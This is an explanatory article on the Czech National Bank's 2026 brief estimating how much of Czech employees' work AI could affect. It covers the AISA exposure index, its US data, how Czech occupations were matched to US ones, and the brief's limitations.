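# The Czech National Bank's 2026 analysis of which Czech workers are exposed to AI

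## What the Czech National Bank published

On average, artificial intelligence (AI) can perform, support or transform 23.2% of the tasks in Czech employees' occupations, according to research that the Czech National Bank, the country's central bank, published in July 2026. The share is low for many employees but much higher for a smaller group, mostly people who work with text, records and data. It is highest in large cities, in finance and information services, and in better-paid jobs.

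Two of the bank's economists, Barbara Livorova and Josef Švéda, made the estimate in a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia: Who Is Affected?* (Research Brief 2/2026).

### The brief and its standing

The Czech National Bank's *Research at CNB* gives 14 July 2026 as the publication date. In EconPapers, an online index of economics papers, the numbering of the *Research Briefs* series starts in 2026 with a brief on geopolitical risk and capital flows. The bank intends the briefs for a broad professional audience and the media. According to the bank's *Research Briefs*, they present completed or continuing research in a less technical form, and the views in them are the authors' own and not necessarily the bank's.

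Livorova and Švéda call the brief "a first glimpse into ongoing research", and the Czech National Bank's staff profile *Josef Švéda* still lists a project on AI and the Czech labour market as work in progress. The 23.2% figure is therefore a first result from two economists. The bank's board has not adopted it, and a fuller paper may revise it. Švéda is deputy director of the bank's research division and leads its internal AI programme. He also helped build the US model from which the brief takes its scores.

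The Czech National Bank's *CNB publishes research priorities for 2026–2028* lists AI, data and the future of money as one of six research areas. The bank's *Research priorities (for 2026–2028)* includes, among the questions for 2026, how the adoption of AI will influence labour markets, inflation expectations and longer-term resilience. This matters to a central bank because workers who become more productive can ease the pressure of wages and costs on prices. A central bank also watches over the stability of banks, which lose money when borrowers in a declining trade or region can no longer repay their loans.

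The brief is a web page in English, and the EconPapers entry for Livorova and Sveda (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia*, lists that page as the only download. The text contains only one exposure value, the average of 23.2%. The other results are in six charts, which show the spread of exposure across employees and exposure by district, sector, wage, age and education, and age and gender. The chart for age and education has the averages printed in its cells. For the other groups, the text describes which have higher or lower exposure but gives no numbers.

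The bank's Czech-language site carries *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* under its English title, and there seems to be no Czech translation. Czech newspapers and broadcasters appear not to have reported on it, although the bank designed the series partly for them.

### What exposure means

Exposure is the share of an occupation's work that AI could perform, support or transform. Livorova and Švéda use the word neutrally, so a high value does not indicate whether AI would complement workers by making them more productive or substitute for them by doing their work.

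The brief's formal definition covers tasks that AI can perform, while its headline result also includes tasks that AI can support or transform. The wider wording suits the number better, because the underlying score multiplies the share of working time spent on a computer by the share of skills within AI's ability, and neither share distinguishes between AI helping workers and replacing them.

For example, an insurance claims clerk reads each claim, compares it with the policy, drafts a decision and phones the customer when there is a dispute. If AI could do or help with the first three tasks, and they make up half of the job, the clerk's exposure is 50%, regardless of what the insurer does.

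If the insurer has a backlog, the clerk may settle more claims in a day and be able to ask for a higher wage. If many customers contest their decisions, the clerk may spend the time freed by AI on telephone calls and difficult cases, keeping the same job title but doing different work. But if the number of claims stays flat and the insurer wants to save money, it may have four clerks do the work of six and cut the other two jobs. An exposure score cannot show which of these will happen, because that depends on demand for the service and the employer's choices, which Livorova and Švéda did not measure.

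Livorova and Švéda say their findings identify where AI is likely to have an effect first and are not a forecast of job losses. They expect that AI may mainly raise the productivity of some workers, while others may have to adjust. The outcome will depend, they say, on how many firms adopt AI, how they reorganise work around it, whether employees can use the tools and whether they get training.

The brief's conclusion could mislead readers because it refers to around a quarter of *employees* working in occupations where AI can meaningfully affect the tasks, whereas the summary and main text refer to about a quarter of *tasks*. These are different quantities. An average of 23.2% could arise if AI could affect 23.2% of every employee's work, or if it could affect all the work of 23.2% of employees and none of anyone else's. The actual distribution lies between these extremes, with many employees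 at low values and a long tail of highly exposed ones. Counting the employees whom AI could "meaningfully" affect requires a threshold, such as a third of tasks, and the brief does not give one, so it supports only the claim about tasks.

### The data and the classifications

The estimate combines Czech data on people with US data on occupations. The Czech data come from the Average Earnings Information System (ISPV in Czech), a twice-yearly survey of employees' pay and hours. The survey covers every firm with at least 250 employees and a sample of smaller ones. Livorova and Švéda consider it representative of Czech employees and used its 2024 records, which describe about 1.8 million people.

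The survey holds records for roughly one person for every three in work. Total employment was 5.53 million at the end of 2025, according to CEIC's *Czech Republic ESA 2010*, which reproduces figures from the Czech Statistical Office. That total includes the self-employed, whom a survey of employees does not cover. The 23.2% therefore leaves out a freelance translator or programmer, even though it would include an employee doing the same work.

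The information about what each job involves comes from O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the importance and difficulty of the skills required. In *The Rise of Generative AI*, Auer, Köpfer and Švéda simulated how far AI could take over the skills of 711 US occupations, and the brief uses their scores.

Scores for US occupations can't be applied directly to Czech records because the two countries classify jobs differently. The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), while Czechia uses CZ-ISCO, which gives each occupation a five-digit code. The first four digits match ESCO, the European classification, and the fifth adds Czech detail. Livorova and Švéda's examples include workers who edit texts (41311), who have high exposure, and people who place and finish concrete (71140), who have low exposure. They had to match each Czech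 occupation to its closest US counterpart before calculating any averages.

### The Czech labour market

The result also depends on the kinds of jobs Czechs have. Manufacturing is the country's largest employer, and its share of employment is one of the highest in the European Union. Wholesale and retail trade is the second-largest employer. Much of this work takes place at a machine, on a production line or in a shop, where AI that handles text and data has fewer uses. In the brief, Livorova and Švéda attribute the lower exposure of smaller and more rural districts to their greater reliance on manufacturing, construction, agriculture, logistics and local services. Prague, Brno and Hradec Králové have more office and professional jobs and are more exposed.

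The Czech Statistical Office's *The unemployment rate was 3.4% in July* (2026) puts the employment rate among people aged 15 to 64 at 75.6%, with 80.1% for men and 71.1% for women. Since July 2023, the rate has fallen by 1.5 percentage points for men and risen by 3.1 for women. The office attributes these changes partly to demography and partly to workers moving into services and care.

Czech news outlets report two different unemployment rates. Augustová's *Česko má nejnižší nezaměstnanost v EU, v říjnu ale mírně vzrostla* (2026) gives the rate used for comparisons across the EU, which was 3% in October 2026, the lowest in the EU, where the average was 6.2%. This rate is based on surveys and measures the share of the labour force that has no work and is looking for it. The Czech Labour Office instead counts registered jobseekers who could start work at once, as a share of everyone aged 15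 to 64. Its rate for October was 5%, with 370,226 people on the register and 106,252 vacancies, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Nezaměstnanost v Česku stagnuje, dál zůstává na 5 procentech. Volných míst přibylo* (2026).

Registered unemployment varies widely within the country. In the Labour Office's September figures, reported in Týden.cz's *Práci hledá přes 368 tisíc Čechů* (2026), it was 3.9% in Prague, 7.3% in the Ústí region in the north-west and 10.5% in Karviná, an old coal-mining district on the Polish border.

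The number of jobseekers per vacancy varies even more. In May, it averaged 1.3 in the two districts surrounding Prague and was about 20 in Karviná, according to Týden.cz's *Nezaměstnanost v Česku klesá, ale stále výrazně převyšuje loňské hodnoty* (2026). Prague employers had 22,416 registered vacancies, close to a quarter of the national total. The labour market was also tight in the industrial district of Mladá Boleslav, home of the carmaker Škoda Auto, with 1.4 jobseekers per vacancy.

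Czech employers have complained for years about a shortage of workers, but with about 3.5 registered jobseekers for every registered vacancy, the country as a whole does not look short of labour. Part of the explanation is that the register misses many openings. In Týden.cz's *Nezaměstnanost v ČR v červnu stagnovala na 4,8 procenta, přibylo volných míst* (2026), published five days before the brief, Radovan Hauk of the consultancy Moore CR estimated the true number of vacancies at about a quarter of a million, two and a half times the official count, because firms now recruit through social networks, job sites and personal recommendation. By his unofficial estimate, there were about 1.4 registered jobseekers for each opening in June.

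The other part is a poor match between people and jobs. Tereza Krček, an analyst at Raiffeisenbank, explained in the same article that firms often want specific skills that jobseekers lack and cannot learn quickly. Two months later, analysts made a similar point in Týden.cz's *Nezaměstnanost v srpnu zůstala na pěti procentech* (2026), saying that vacancies are often in the wrong region or do not suit the unemployed. So particular occupations and places are short of workers, while several districts have many more jobseekers than vacancies.

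Foreign workers fill much of the gap. Nearly one million foreign employees work in Czechia, according to central bank data reported in *New figures debunk myths about Czechia's foreign workforce* (Zahradnicek-Haas, 2026). They work in factories and on building sites, and also in technology and finance, which are highly exposed to AI. Jakub Seidler, a member of the central bank's board, thinks the Czech labour market can no longer do without them.

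Exposure to AI is high in some places where unemployment is low. Prague and Hradec Králové, two of the cities where AI could affect the most work, are in regions where registered unemployment was 3.9% and 4.1% in September. An office worker in Prague who lost a job to AI would therefore be looking for another in one of the country's tightest labour markets. How much that would help depends on which jobs are vacant, since an opening for a welder or a warehouse worker is of little use to an insurance clerk.

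## How the exposure score is calculated

The scores behind the 23.2% figure come from a model of the US labour market. Auer and colleagues published it in September 2024 through the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The Czech National Bank issued a version of the paper in May 2025 with the same headline results. In their simulation, Auer and colleagues assumed that AI had reached a certain level of ability and calculated how much of the work in each occupation it would then affect, without testing any AI system.

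The model assumes that AI affects work people do on a computer, and that it can handle a skill only if the job does not require too high a level of that skill. Auer, Köpfer and Švéda turned each assumption into a percentage for every occupation and multiplied the two to get the AI Share Automatability (AISA) index. Despite the name, a high score does not mean that employers will automate the job.

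### Time spent on a computer

O*NET, the US occupational database, holds about 19,000 task descriptions. The occupations in the model have an average of 24 tasks each. Fundraising managers have 16, which include managing budgets, writing press releases and planning silent auctions and golf events. The lists don't include working hours, so Auer and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, each occupation's name and task list and asked it to estimate how much of their working time people spend on a computer, on talking to people and on physical activities.

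The computer share is T:

T = time spent working on a computer ÷ total working time

Online meetings count as talking to people, so a manager who spends most of the day on video calls has a low T despite working at a screen.

T averages 43.3% across the US economy, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. Workers in business, finance, architecture and engineering spend a very high share of their time on computers. Sales and personal care involve more talking, while production, construction and farming are mostly physical.

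A language model estimated these figures from job descriptions, and the authors did not compare them with records of real working days. They point to a 2023 study by Eloundou and co-authors in which people and GPT-4 rated which tasks language models could speed up, and the two sets of ratings were highly correlated. This is only indirect support, because judging whether AI could speed up a task is different from judging how much of the week the task takes.

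A comparison with an older index gives more direct evidence. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) used a crowdsourced survey to link ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, then weighted the results by how much each occupation relies on each ability. Across occupations, the correlation between their index and T is 0.863, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. GPT-4's estimates therefore rank occupations much as a measure based on people's answers does.

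The correlation does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If GPT-4 had overestimated computer time by a fifth in every occupation, the correlation would be the same, but every exposure score would be a fifth too high. Auer and colleagues also ran the model with the older index in place of T, which raised the scores by 11 percentage points on average. They warn against giving that increase much weight, because the index measures occupations only relative to one another.

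Another weakness is that T comes from a single language model, GPT-4. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, recommend putting questions about AI and jobs to several language models and combining the answers. Any one model may have biases, and disagreement between models helps show how uncertain a rating is. T has no such measure of uncertainty.

### Skills within AI's ability

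The other half of the score depends on how difficult a job's skills are. O*NET rates around 33 cognitive skills for each occupation, including reading comprehension, mathematics and negotiation. Its data come from people who do the job, occupational experts and job analysts, according to O*NET's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Each skill has two ratings. Its importance, I, runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Its level, L, measures how much of the skill the job requires, and the model uses it as the skill's difficulty.

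A skill can be important in two jobs but needed at a much higher level in one of them. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* uses speaking as an example. Greeting tourists and explaining the attractions is level 2, interviewing job applicants is level 4, and arguing a case before the US Supreme Court is level 6. O*NET displays levels on a 100-point scale, and its speaking scores convert to about 4.9 for lawyers and about 3.8 for paralegals.

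The AI capability level, κ (the Greek letter kappa), is on the same scale. A skill is within AI's ability if its difficulty is no higher than κ. In symbols, each skill has a marker, a, that is either 1 or 0:

a = 1 if L ≤ κ

a = 0 if L > κ

At κ = 2.0, AI has the speaking skills that an industrial truck operator needs. At 3.0, it also has the operations monitoring skills of a registered nurse, and at 4.0, it has the active listening skills of an air traffic controller. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia*, Livorova and Švéda set κ at 3.2, a value they consider consistent with related estimates.

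O*NET also rates abilities by level. For written comprehension, its *Level Scale Anchors* lists understanding highway signs as level 2 and understanding an apartment lease as level 4. Taken literally, a κ of 3.2 would mean that AI could not understand the lease, although people already use chatbots to summarise such documents. It is therefore safer to treat κ as a setting in the model than as a measurement of what AI can do.

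Auer and colleagues describe the difficulty scale as running from 0 to 6, but O*NET collected the ratings on a scale from 0 to 7. This may be because the highest rating in their data is 6. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores, because the model compares each rating directly with κ. On the 0 to 7 scale, however, 3.2 is slightly below the middle rather than slightly above it.

The share of an occupation's skills within AI's ability is A:

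A = Σ(a × I) ÷ ΣI

In words, A is the total importance of the skills within AI's ability, divided by the total importance of all the occupation's skills.

This weighting makes important skills count for more, but because the importance scale starts at 1 instead of 0, a skill that a job hardly needs still has about a fifth of the weight of an essential one. Less important skills also tend to be easier. Writers, for example, need mathematics only at about level 1.5. Easy skills that play almost no part in a job can therefore raise its score.

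### The score for one occupation

The exposure score is the product of the two shares:

AISA = T × A

In words, it is the share of working time spent on a computer multiplied by the share of skills within AI's ability.

This example uses an invented occupation, a complaints officer at an energy company who spends 60% of the working day on a computer (T = 0.60). The job has six skills instead of about 33 to keep the arithmetic short.

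| Skill | Difficulty (L) | Importance (I) | Within AI's ability at κ = 3.2? | Importance that counts towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.5 | 4 | No | 0 |
| Writing | 3.0 | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Speaking | 3.1 | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mathematics | 2.5 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Negotiation | 3.8 | 2 | No | 0 |
| Instructing | 2.8 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Total | | 16 | | 10 |

A is 10/16, or 62.5%, and the exposure score is 0.60 × 0.625 = 37.5%. Four of the six skills are within AI's ability, so A would be 67% if all skills counted equally. It is lower because reading, one of the two most important skills, is too difficult for AI.

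Small changes in κ can change the score substantially in this example. At κ = 3.0, speaking is no longer within AI's ability, and the score falls to about 26%. At κ = 3.5, reading is also within AI's ability, and the score rises to 52.5%. Real occupations have more skills, so their scores move in smaller steps, but each skill still counts either in full or not at all. An error of a tenth of a point in a skill's difficulty rating can change whether it counts.

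The score cannot exceed T. Even if AI mastered every skill, the complaints officer's exposure would be 60% and the US average would be 43.3%. A footnote in the paper gives this maximum of 43.3% as the average at κ = 4.0, but the abstract gives 36%, which seems to be correct.

For an industry or a whole economy, Auer and colleagues average the scores of all its occupations, weighting each by the number of people employed in it (N):

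Average AISA = Σ(AISA × N) ÷ ΣN

At κ = 3.0, the US average is 18.4% in the paper's main text and 17% in its abstract. T averages 43.3% and A averages 56.1%, and the product of these averages is 24.3%. The actual average is lower because occupations with a lot of computer work tend to require harder skills, so a high T often goes with a low A.

Auer and colleagues published a data set with the time shares, the share of skills within AI's ability and the exposure score for each US occupation, at capability levels from 1 to 6.

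### Why cleaners, lawyers and office clerks score differently

Because the score is a product, an occupation needs both a lot of computer time and fairly easy skills to score highly. Even at κ = 2.0, more than 40% of the cognitive skills in building cleaning and grounds maintenance are within AI's ability, but these workers spend little time on a computer. If a cleaner had an A of 80% and a T of 5%, the score would be 4%. The high A would mean that the job requires only a modest level of reading, listening and similar skills, not that AI could do most of the cleaning.

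Many other low-paid jobs also have lower exposure, which Auer and colleagues attribute to the physical work involved, such as changing a hospital bed, rather than to the difficulty of the skills required.

Lawyers spend much of their time on a computer, but at κ = 3.0 only around 20% of the skills in legal occupations are within AI's ability. The shares in engineering and management are similarly low. Scores in all three fields would therefore rise considerably if AI became more capable, while a cleaner's score would hardly change.

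Office and administrative support combines high computer use with relatively easy skills. It scores almost 40% at κ = 3.0, while most other occupational groups score between 10% and 25%. A clerk in a law firm can therefore be more exposed than a lawyer there.

### Work and costs that the model leaves out

Auer and colleagues exclude physical work entirely. They accept that better robots may eventually take over some of it, but they expect this to take longer and did not try to model it. The exclusion has a large effect on the results because Czechia has so many factory jobs. A machine operator scores low largely because of this exclusion, so the low score is not evidence that robots could not do the work.

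The main version of the model also excludes time spent talking to people. Its authors expect AI to spread more slowly there because people would first have to accept it. They acknowledge that AI might handle some conversations, such as online meetings with clients or taking orders in a restaurant, so they tested a version that adds a quarter of social time (S) to computer time:

Adjusted T = T + 0.25 × S

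If the complaints officer spent 30% of the day talking to people, the adjusted T would be 67.5% and the exposure score would rise from 37.5% to about 42%. Across the model, the adjustment raises scores by 5.41 percentage points on average and lifts the maximum US average from 43.3% to 51.8%. The increase in the maximum implies that, by GPT-4's estimates, Americans spend about a third of their working time talking to people.

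The quarter of social time is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate. Counting half would double the increase to about 10.8 points. The 5.41 points also appear to be an average over many capability levels and wage groups, so adding them to the Czech figure of 23.2% would only roughly indicate the effect. Excluding social time matters most for people such as receptionists and call-centre agents, whose work is largely conversation.

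Another omission may instead have led existing studies to overstate how much of a job AI can do. Putka and colleagues argue that research on AI and jobs has concentrated on tasks and neglected what psychologists call contextual performance, which is other behaviour that organisations depend on, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind. They expect AI to have less effect on this behaviour. They also point out that the parts of a job depend on one another, and that adding up separate scores can miss this. The AISA index has the same limitation, because it combines ratings of separate skills without measuring how they fit together in a working day.

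The model also leaves out the cost of introducing AI. A firm may have to buy software, connect it to its records, check the output and retrain staff, and for a small firm this may cost more than it saves. Auer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Svanberg and co-authors, which found that only 23% of the work exposed to computer vision would be economical to automate. That percentage may not apply to office work, since a chatbot subscription is much cheaper than a custom vision system, but it shows that much of the work counted as exposed can be unprofitable to automate.

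The AISA index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so an accountant who prepares payrolls all day scores the same as one who spends most of the week advising clients. Most exposure indices overlook such differences between jobs within an occupation, according to *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025). The index in that paper instead uses British workers' own reports of how important various tasks are in their jobs.

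### Treating computer time and skills as unrelated

Multiplying T by A assumes that people use the same mix of skills on a computer as in the rest of their work. Auer and colleagues describe this as a simplification, noting that people are more likely to use a computer for writing than for negotiating.

The formula does not account for how computer time is divided between tasks, which can make a large difference to a single occupation's exposure. The complaints officer spends 60 of every 100 working hours on a computer, and the formula counts 37.5 of them as exposed regardless of the task. If 40 of those 60 hours were spent reading case files and 20 writing replies, only the 20 hours of writing would be exposed, because reading is too difficult for AI at κ = 3.2. If the officer spent all 60 hours writing, all 60 would be exposed.

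GPT-4 used the task descriptions only to estimate how people divide their time. The rest of the score comes from general skills, so nobody judged whether AI could do any particular task.

The analysis suggests weighting each skill separately once more is known about how people use AI at work. Some of that information is now available from several studies, reviewed by Putka and colleagues, that matched conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to O*NET tasks or work activities. These conversations show what people ask AI to do, but they mostly cover chat applications and miss other uses of AI at work.

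The model also applies the same κ to every skill, so it assumes that AI that can do mathematics at level 3.2 can also negotiate at level 3.2. Its authors recognise that AI may become good at mathematics much sooner than at negotiation. Putka and colleagues propose an index for O*NET that would avoid this problem because it would be based on whether current AI can reach the level the job requires in each skill.

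### Replacing the skill ratings

O*NET also rates occupations by abilities and by work activities, so Auer and colleagues could test whether their results depend on the choice of skills. They first replaced the skills with 21 cognitive abilities, such as deductive reasoning and written comprehension. The scores were 3.53 percentage points lower on average but followed almost the same pattern, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. That difference matters little for comparing occupations, but it would reduce a national average of 23.2% by about 15%.

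They then used 41 work activities, such as coordinating the work of other people, and reported very similar results. This comparison seems to contain a mistake. The authors converted the activities' difficulty ratings from a 0–7 scale to a 0–6 scale to match the skills, but O*NET uses the 0–7 scale for both. The conversion lowered these ratings by about a seventh, which brought more activities within AI's ability. Without it, the scores based on work activities would have been lower.

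Both tests show that the ranking of occupations does not depend much on which O*NET ratings the model uses. They keep GPT-4's estimates of computer time and the rule that a skill counts fully or not at all, so they cannot show whether those estimates or the cut-off are right.

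## How US scores were applied to Czech workers

Livorova and Švéda used AI to do much of the matching between Czech and US occupations. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* outlines the method but reports no test of how often the AI chose a good match.

### Why the codes do not line up

CZ-ISCO is the Czech version of ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, according to the Czech Statistical Office (ČSÚ, 2010). ESCO, the European classification, also takes its top four levels from ISCO-08 (ESCO, *Occupations*), so the first four digits of the Czech and European codes match. Below that level, the two systems divide occupations differently.

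Each additional digit makes a Czech code more specific. The code 5 stands for service and sales workers, 5132 for bartenders and related workers, and 51322 for baristas. According to ČSÚ's *Klasifikace zaměstnání ponovu* (2011), the statisticians split only the four-digit groups they considered too broad and gave each of the others a single five-digit code with the same name.

Where they did split a group, the jobs in it can be quite different. Group 3313, for example, contains payroll accountants, pricing and budgeting staff, and personnel staff (Bolková and Chovanec, 2026, *Jak se orientovat v klasifikaci CZ-ISCO při zařazování pracovních pozic*, a webinar for employers). Existing tables for converting ESCO codes to US codes can follow a Czech code only as far as the fourth digit, so all the jobs in group 3313 would get the same score. Livorova and Švéda wanted to keep the Czech detail,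 so they did not rely on these tables alone.

### From a Czech code to a US score

Livorova and Švéda used AI to describe the tasks in each Czech occupation and find the US occupation that matches it best. They also used the ESCO conversion tables to make the match more robust. They then gave each Czech occupation the exposure score that Auer and colleagues had calculated for its US counterpart.

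AI probably had to write the descriptions because no official ones exist at this level of detail. The statistical office's explanatory notes and the English names both stop at the four-digit groups, according to *Otázky & odpovědi* by TREXIMA, the company that processes the Czech earnings survey.

The table follows code 41311, one of the brief's examples. The brief's text does not give the code's US match or score.

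| Stage | Result for code 41311 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Czech occupation | Workers for editing texts | Brief |
| Task description | Types up drafts and recordings, corrects and formats documents, files the finished text | Illustrative |
| Closest US occupation | Word processors and typists | Illustrative |
| Comparison with the ESCO tables | Group 4131 covers typists and word-processing operators, which supports the match | Illustrative |
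| Exposure score | 80% of time on a computer × 60% of skills within AI's ability = 48% | Illustrative |

The tables matter here because the English name is misleading. An AI relying on the words "editing texts" might choose the US occupation of editor, which involves commissioning and revising work for publication. Editors need more difficult reading and writing skills. If only 30% of their skills were within AI's ability, the score would be 24%, half as high. The four-digit group covers typists, so checking it would reveal the mistake.

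Livorova and Švéda do not explain in the text which AI model they used, how they measured the closeness of a match, or what they did when the AI and the tables disagreed.

The European Commission's work on its own conversion table gives some idea of how reliable such matching is. Its ESCO team trained a language model to compare job titles and descriptions in ESCO and O*NET, and used it to find ten possible European matches for each US occupation. A member of the team judged each match, a second person checked the judgement, and a third joined in if they disagreed. The US Department of Labor then reviewed the results.

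Where a US occupation had an exact European equivalent, the Commission's best model ranked it first in 85% of cases, so accepting its first choice unchecked would have missed the other 15%. The team did this work in 2021 and 2022, and language models have improved greatly since, so the error rate in the Czech exercise may be much lower. But people checked every pair in the Commission's work, so it could correct the model's mistakes, and Livorova and Švéda mention no such review.

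### Which employees the data cover

The Czech data came from ISPV, an earnings survey run by the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (MPSV in Czech). The survey has two parts. The wage sphere covers businesses and other employers that set pay under the ordinary rules of the labour code. The salary sphere covers government offices, most schools, part of the health service, the army, the police and other employers that pay by state salary rules.

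The brief appears to use only the wage sphere. MPSV's *Mzdová sféra* (2025) counts 1.777 million jobs in the wage sphere for 2024, which matches the brief's 1.8 million people. MPSV's *Platová sféra* (2025) counts another 766,000 jobs in the salary sphere, so the two would total about 2.5 million. The brief's description of how the survey samples firms also fits the wage sphere, and ČSÚ uses the abbreviation ISPV for the wage sphere alone.

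If this is right, the 23.2% leaves out most teachers and civil servants. The wage-sphere data include only 161 employers in education and 14 in public administration, while the salary sphere has 7,578 in education and 3,869 in public administration. Any result for these two sectors would describe a small and unusual part of them.

The effect on the national average is harder to judge. Professionals and technicians hold about 59% of salary-sphere jobs, which suggests high exposure, but many of them are teachers, nurses and police officers who spend much of the day with people. The gap probably does not change the average by much, because the salary sphere is less than a quarter of the size of the wage sphere. The combined average would be about 24.4% if the salary sphere's average exposure were 30%, and about 21.7% if it were 15%.

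Other workers are missing from the survey whichever part of it the brief uses. Wage-sphere employers report only staff in a standard employment relationship. ČSÚ's *Struktura klasifikace*, the official list of employment statuses, has separate categories for the self-employed, employers, family members who help in a business, and people hired under work agreements, a lighter contract common in casual and part-time work. The survey therefore leaves out a student who enters data for a firm under such an agreement.

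The ministry's published pay tables also exclude jobs of less than 30 hours a week and people with less than one paid month in the period, according to MPSV. The brief does not mention these exclusions. Its figure of 1.8 million records seems to be the total before the ministry applies them, so it may include part-time employees.

### How the average is taken

Each employee receives the score of their occupation, and the national figure is the average across employees. In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 60 machine operators have a score of 5%, 25 shop assistants have 15% and 15 payroll clerks have 55%. The average is (60 × 5% + 25 × 15% + 15 × 55%) ÷ 100 = 15%. A simple average of the three occupations' scores would be 25%, because the payroll clerks would count as much as the machine operators.

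The survey is a sample, and it is much more likely to include employees of large firms. The table below shows how the chance of selection depends on size for most businesses, according to the survey's technical appendix from MPSV. The last column is one divided by the sampling rate.

| Employees in the firm | Share of firms sampled | Employees that each record represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1.2% | about 83 |
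| 10 to 49 | 4.5% | about 22 |
| 50 to 249 | 15% | about 7 |
| 250 or more | 100% | 1 |

The ministry corrects for this with weights. It starts from each firm's chance of selection, adjusts for firms that did not reply, and calibrates the weights so the totals match the statistical office's figures for employees and wages in each industry. The smallest firms have the largest weights. In the ministry's first release for 2024, the weighted records represent the equivalent of 3.01 million employees paid for the full year.

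With a weight w for each employee, the average becomes:

Average AISA = Σ(w × AISA) ÷ Σw

Livorova and Švéda describe their averages as "employee-weighted", which could mean that they used the ministry's weights or that they counted each record once. They consider the data representative because of the survey's design. That is reasonable for the weighted data, but the unweighted records include far too many people from large firms.

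Suppose 1,000 people work in large firms with an average exposure of 20%, and another 1,000 work in firms of 10 to 49 employees with an average of 30%. The true average is 25%. The survey would hold about 1,000 records from the first group and 45 from the second, so the unweighted average would be 20.4%.

In Czechia the bias could go either way, because small firms include accountants and software companies as well as restaurants and builders. Finance, one of the most exposed sectors, is over-represented in the raw records because the survey includes every financial institution with at least 50 employees, so an unweighted average would count too many people from medium-sized financial firms. Livorova and Švéda could show which way the bias goes by publishing the figure with and without the ministry's weights.

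### Errors in the codes and matches

Some errors arise before matching, because employers choose the codes. Bolková and Chovanec warn them not to go by job title alone. A warehouse worker may belong under 43210 (warehouse clerks), 83443 (storekeepers and operators of handling trucks) or 93331 (warehouse labourers), depending on the person's duties. The first is office work and the other two are manual, so a wrong code could change the exposure score considerably.

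Codes that end in 9 cause a different difficulty because they collect jobs that fit nowhere else in their group. Code 33139, for example, includes tax clerks, controlling staff and people who prepare financial reports. AI has to write one list of tasks for all of them and match it to one US occupation, although there may be no occupation that fits them all.

The descriptions may also be wrong. An AI model that has learned more about American jobs than Czech ones might describe the American version of an occupation. Its description would then closely match the US one even if the Czech job were different. Bolková and Chovanec caution employers that publicly available AI is not always right about CZ-ISCO codes. They work for TREXIMA, which sells its own coding tool, but the warning is plausible because the most detailed level of the classification has no official descriptions.

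Everyone with the same occupation code shares the same error, so the large number of records does not reduce these errors. Code 83443 covers about 89,400 employees in the wage sphere, or 3% of the total. If its score were 20 percentage points too high, the national average would be about 0.6 points too high. Errors in different occupations would partly cancel out in that average, but they could distort the result for a district or sector that depends on a few occupations.

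Each occupation has a single score, so any difference between two districts in the brief comes from their mix of occupations. If payroll accountants in Prague kept all their records electronically and those in Karviná still worked largely on paper, both groups would get the same score.

The brief addresses only one of these problems, the choice of US match, using the ESCO tables. It does not report how often the tables confirmed that choice. It also includes no check of the task descriptions by people who know the jobs, no comparison with a second AI model and no estimate of the variation within occupations. A published list of the matches would let others examine the largest occupations by hand.

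### US task data and European jobs

Even when occupation codes match perfectly, the ratings applied to Czech workers still come from the US. Economists have often accepted this. Poland's Institute for Structural Research (IBS) publishes files for applying O*NET data to European occupations, *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016), and a 2018 study by Hardy, Keister and Lewandowski on the changing tasks of European jobs accompanies them. The brief therefore follows an established practice, although frequent use does not show that the US ratings are accurate for Europe.

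The classifications give some support to the practice. ČSÚ's *Metodická příručka*, the manual for CZ-ISCO, sets out the principle that jobs with the same tasks belong in the same place, even if countries require different qualifications for them. The ESCO team also linked every European occupation to at least one in O*NET. Some links are exact, while others connect an occupation to one that is broader, narrower or only close.

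This evidence concerns written job descriptions, so it does not show that a Czech accountant spends as much of the week on a computer as an American one, or needs the same level of mathematics. A survey of Czech employees about their own work could show whether this is true. The British exposure index uses answers from such a survey of British workers.

Without such a survey, the size of the error is unknown. If Czech employees in every occupation spent a tenth less of their working time on computers than their US counterparts, the average would fall from 23.2% to 20.9%. If only some occupations differed, such as clerks in small firms that still keep paper records, the ranking of occupations could also change.

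## Which Czech workers are most exposed

The average exposure of 23.2% is equivalent to about nine hours of a 40-hour week. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* shows a smoothed curve of all employees' scores, which peaks at low exposure and has a long tail of high scores. Very high scores usually pull the average above the median in a distribution like this, so more than half of employees probably have exposure below 23.2%.

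Livorova and Švéda conclude that AI is unlikely to affect the whole labour market at once, although the order in which occupations change will also depend on which employers adopt it early.

### A quarter of tasks or a quarter of employees

The brief's conclusion refers to a quarter of employees, not a quarter of tasks, and the difference matters because exposure is so uneven. The table compares three hypothetical workforces of 100 people, each with an average exposure of 25%.

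| Workforce | Average exposure | Employees with at least 20% exposure | Employees with at least 50% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 25% | 25% | 100 | 0 |
| 25 at 100% and 75 at zero | 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 50 at 10%, 30 at 30% and 20 at 55% | 25% | 50 | 20 |

The second workforce is the only one where having a quarter of tasks exposed means that a quarter of employees are exposed, whatever the threshold. That workforce could not occur under the brief's method, because an occupation would score 100% only if people in it spent all their time on a computer.

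The last workforce is closest to the Czech pattern. Half or a fifth of its employees are exposed, depending on the threshold. Some threshold would give about a quarter in almost any workforce, so the brief's conclusion may be true for an intended but unstated threshold.

Because average exposure is 23.2%, at most about 46% of employees can have exposure of 50% or higher. If that share were larger, the average would be above 23.2% even if everyone else had zero exposure.

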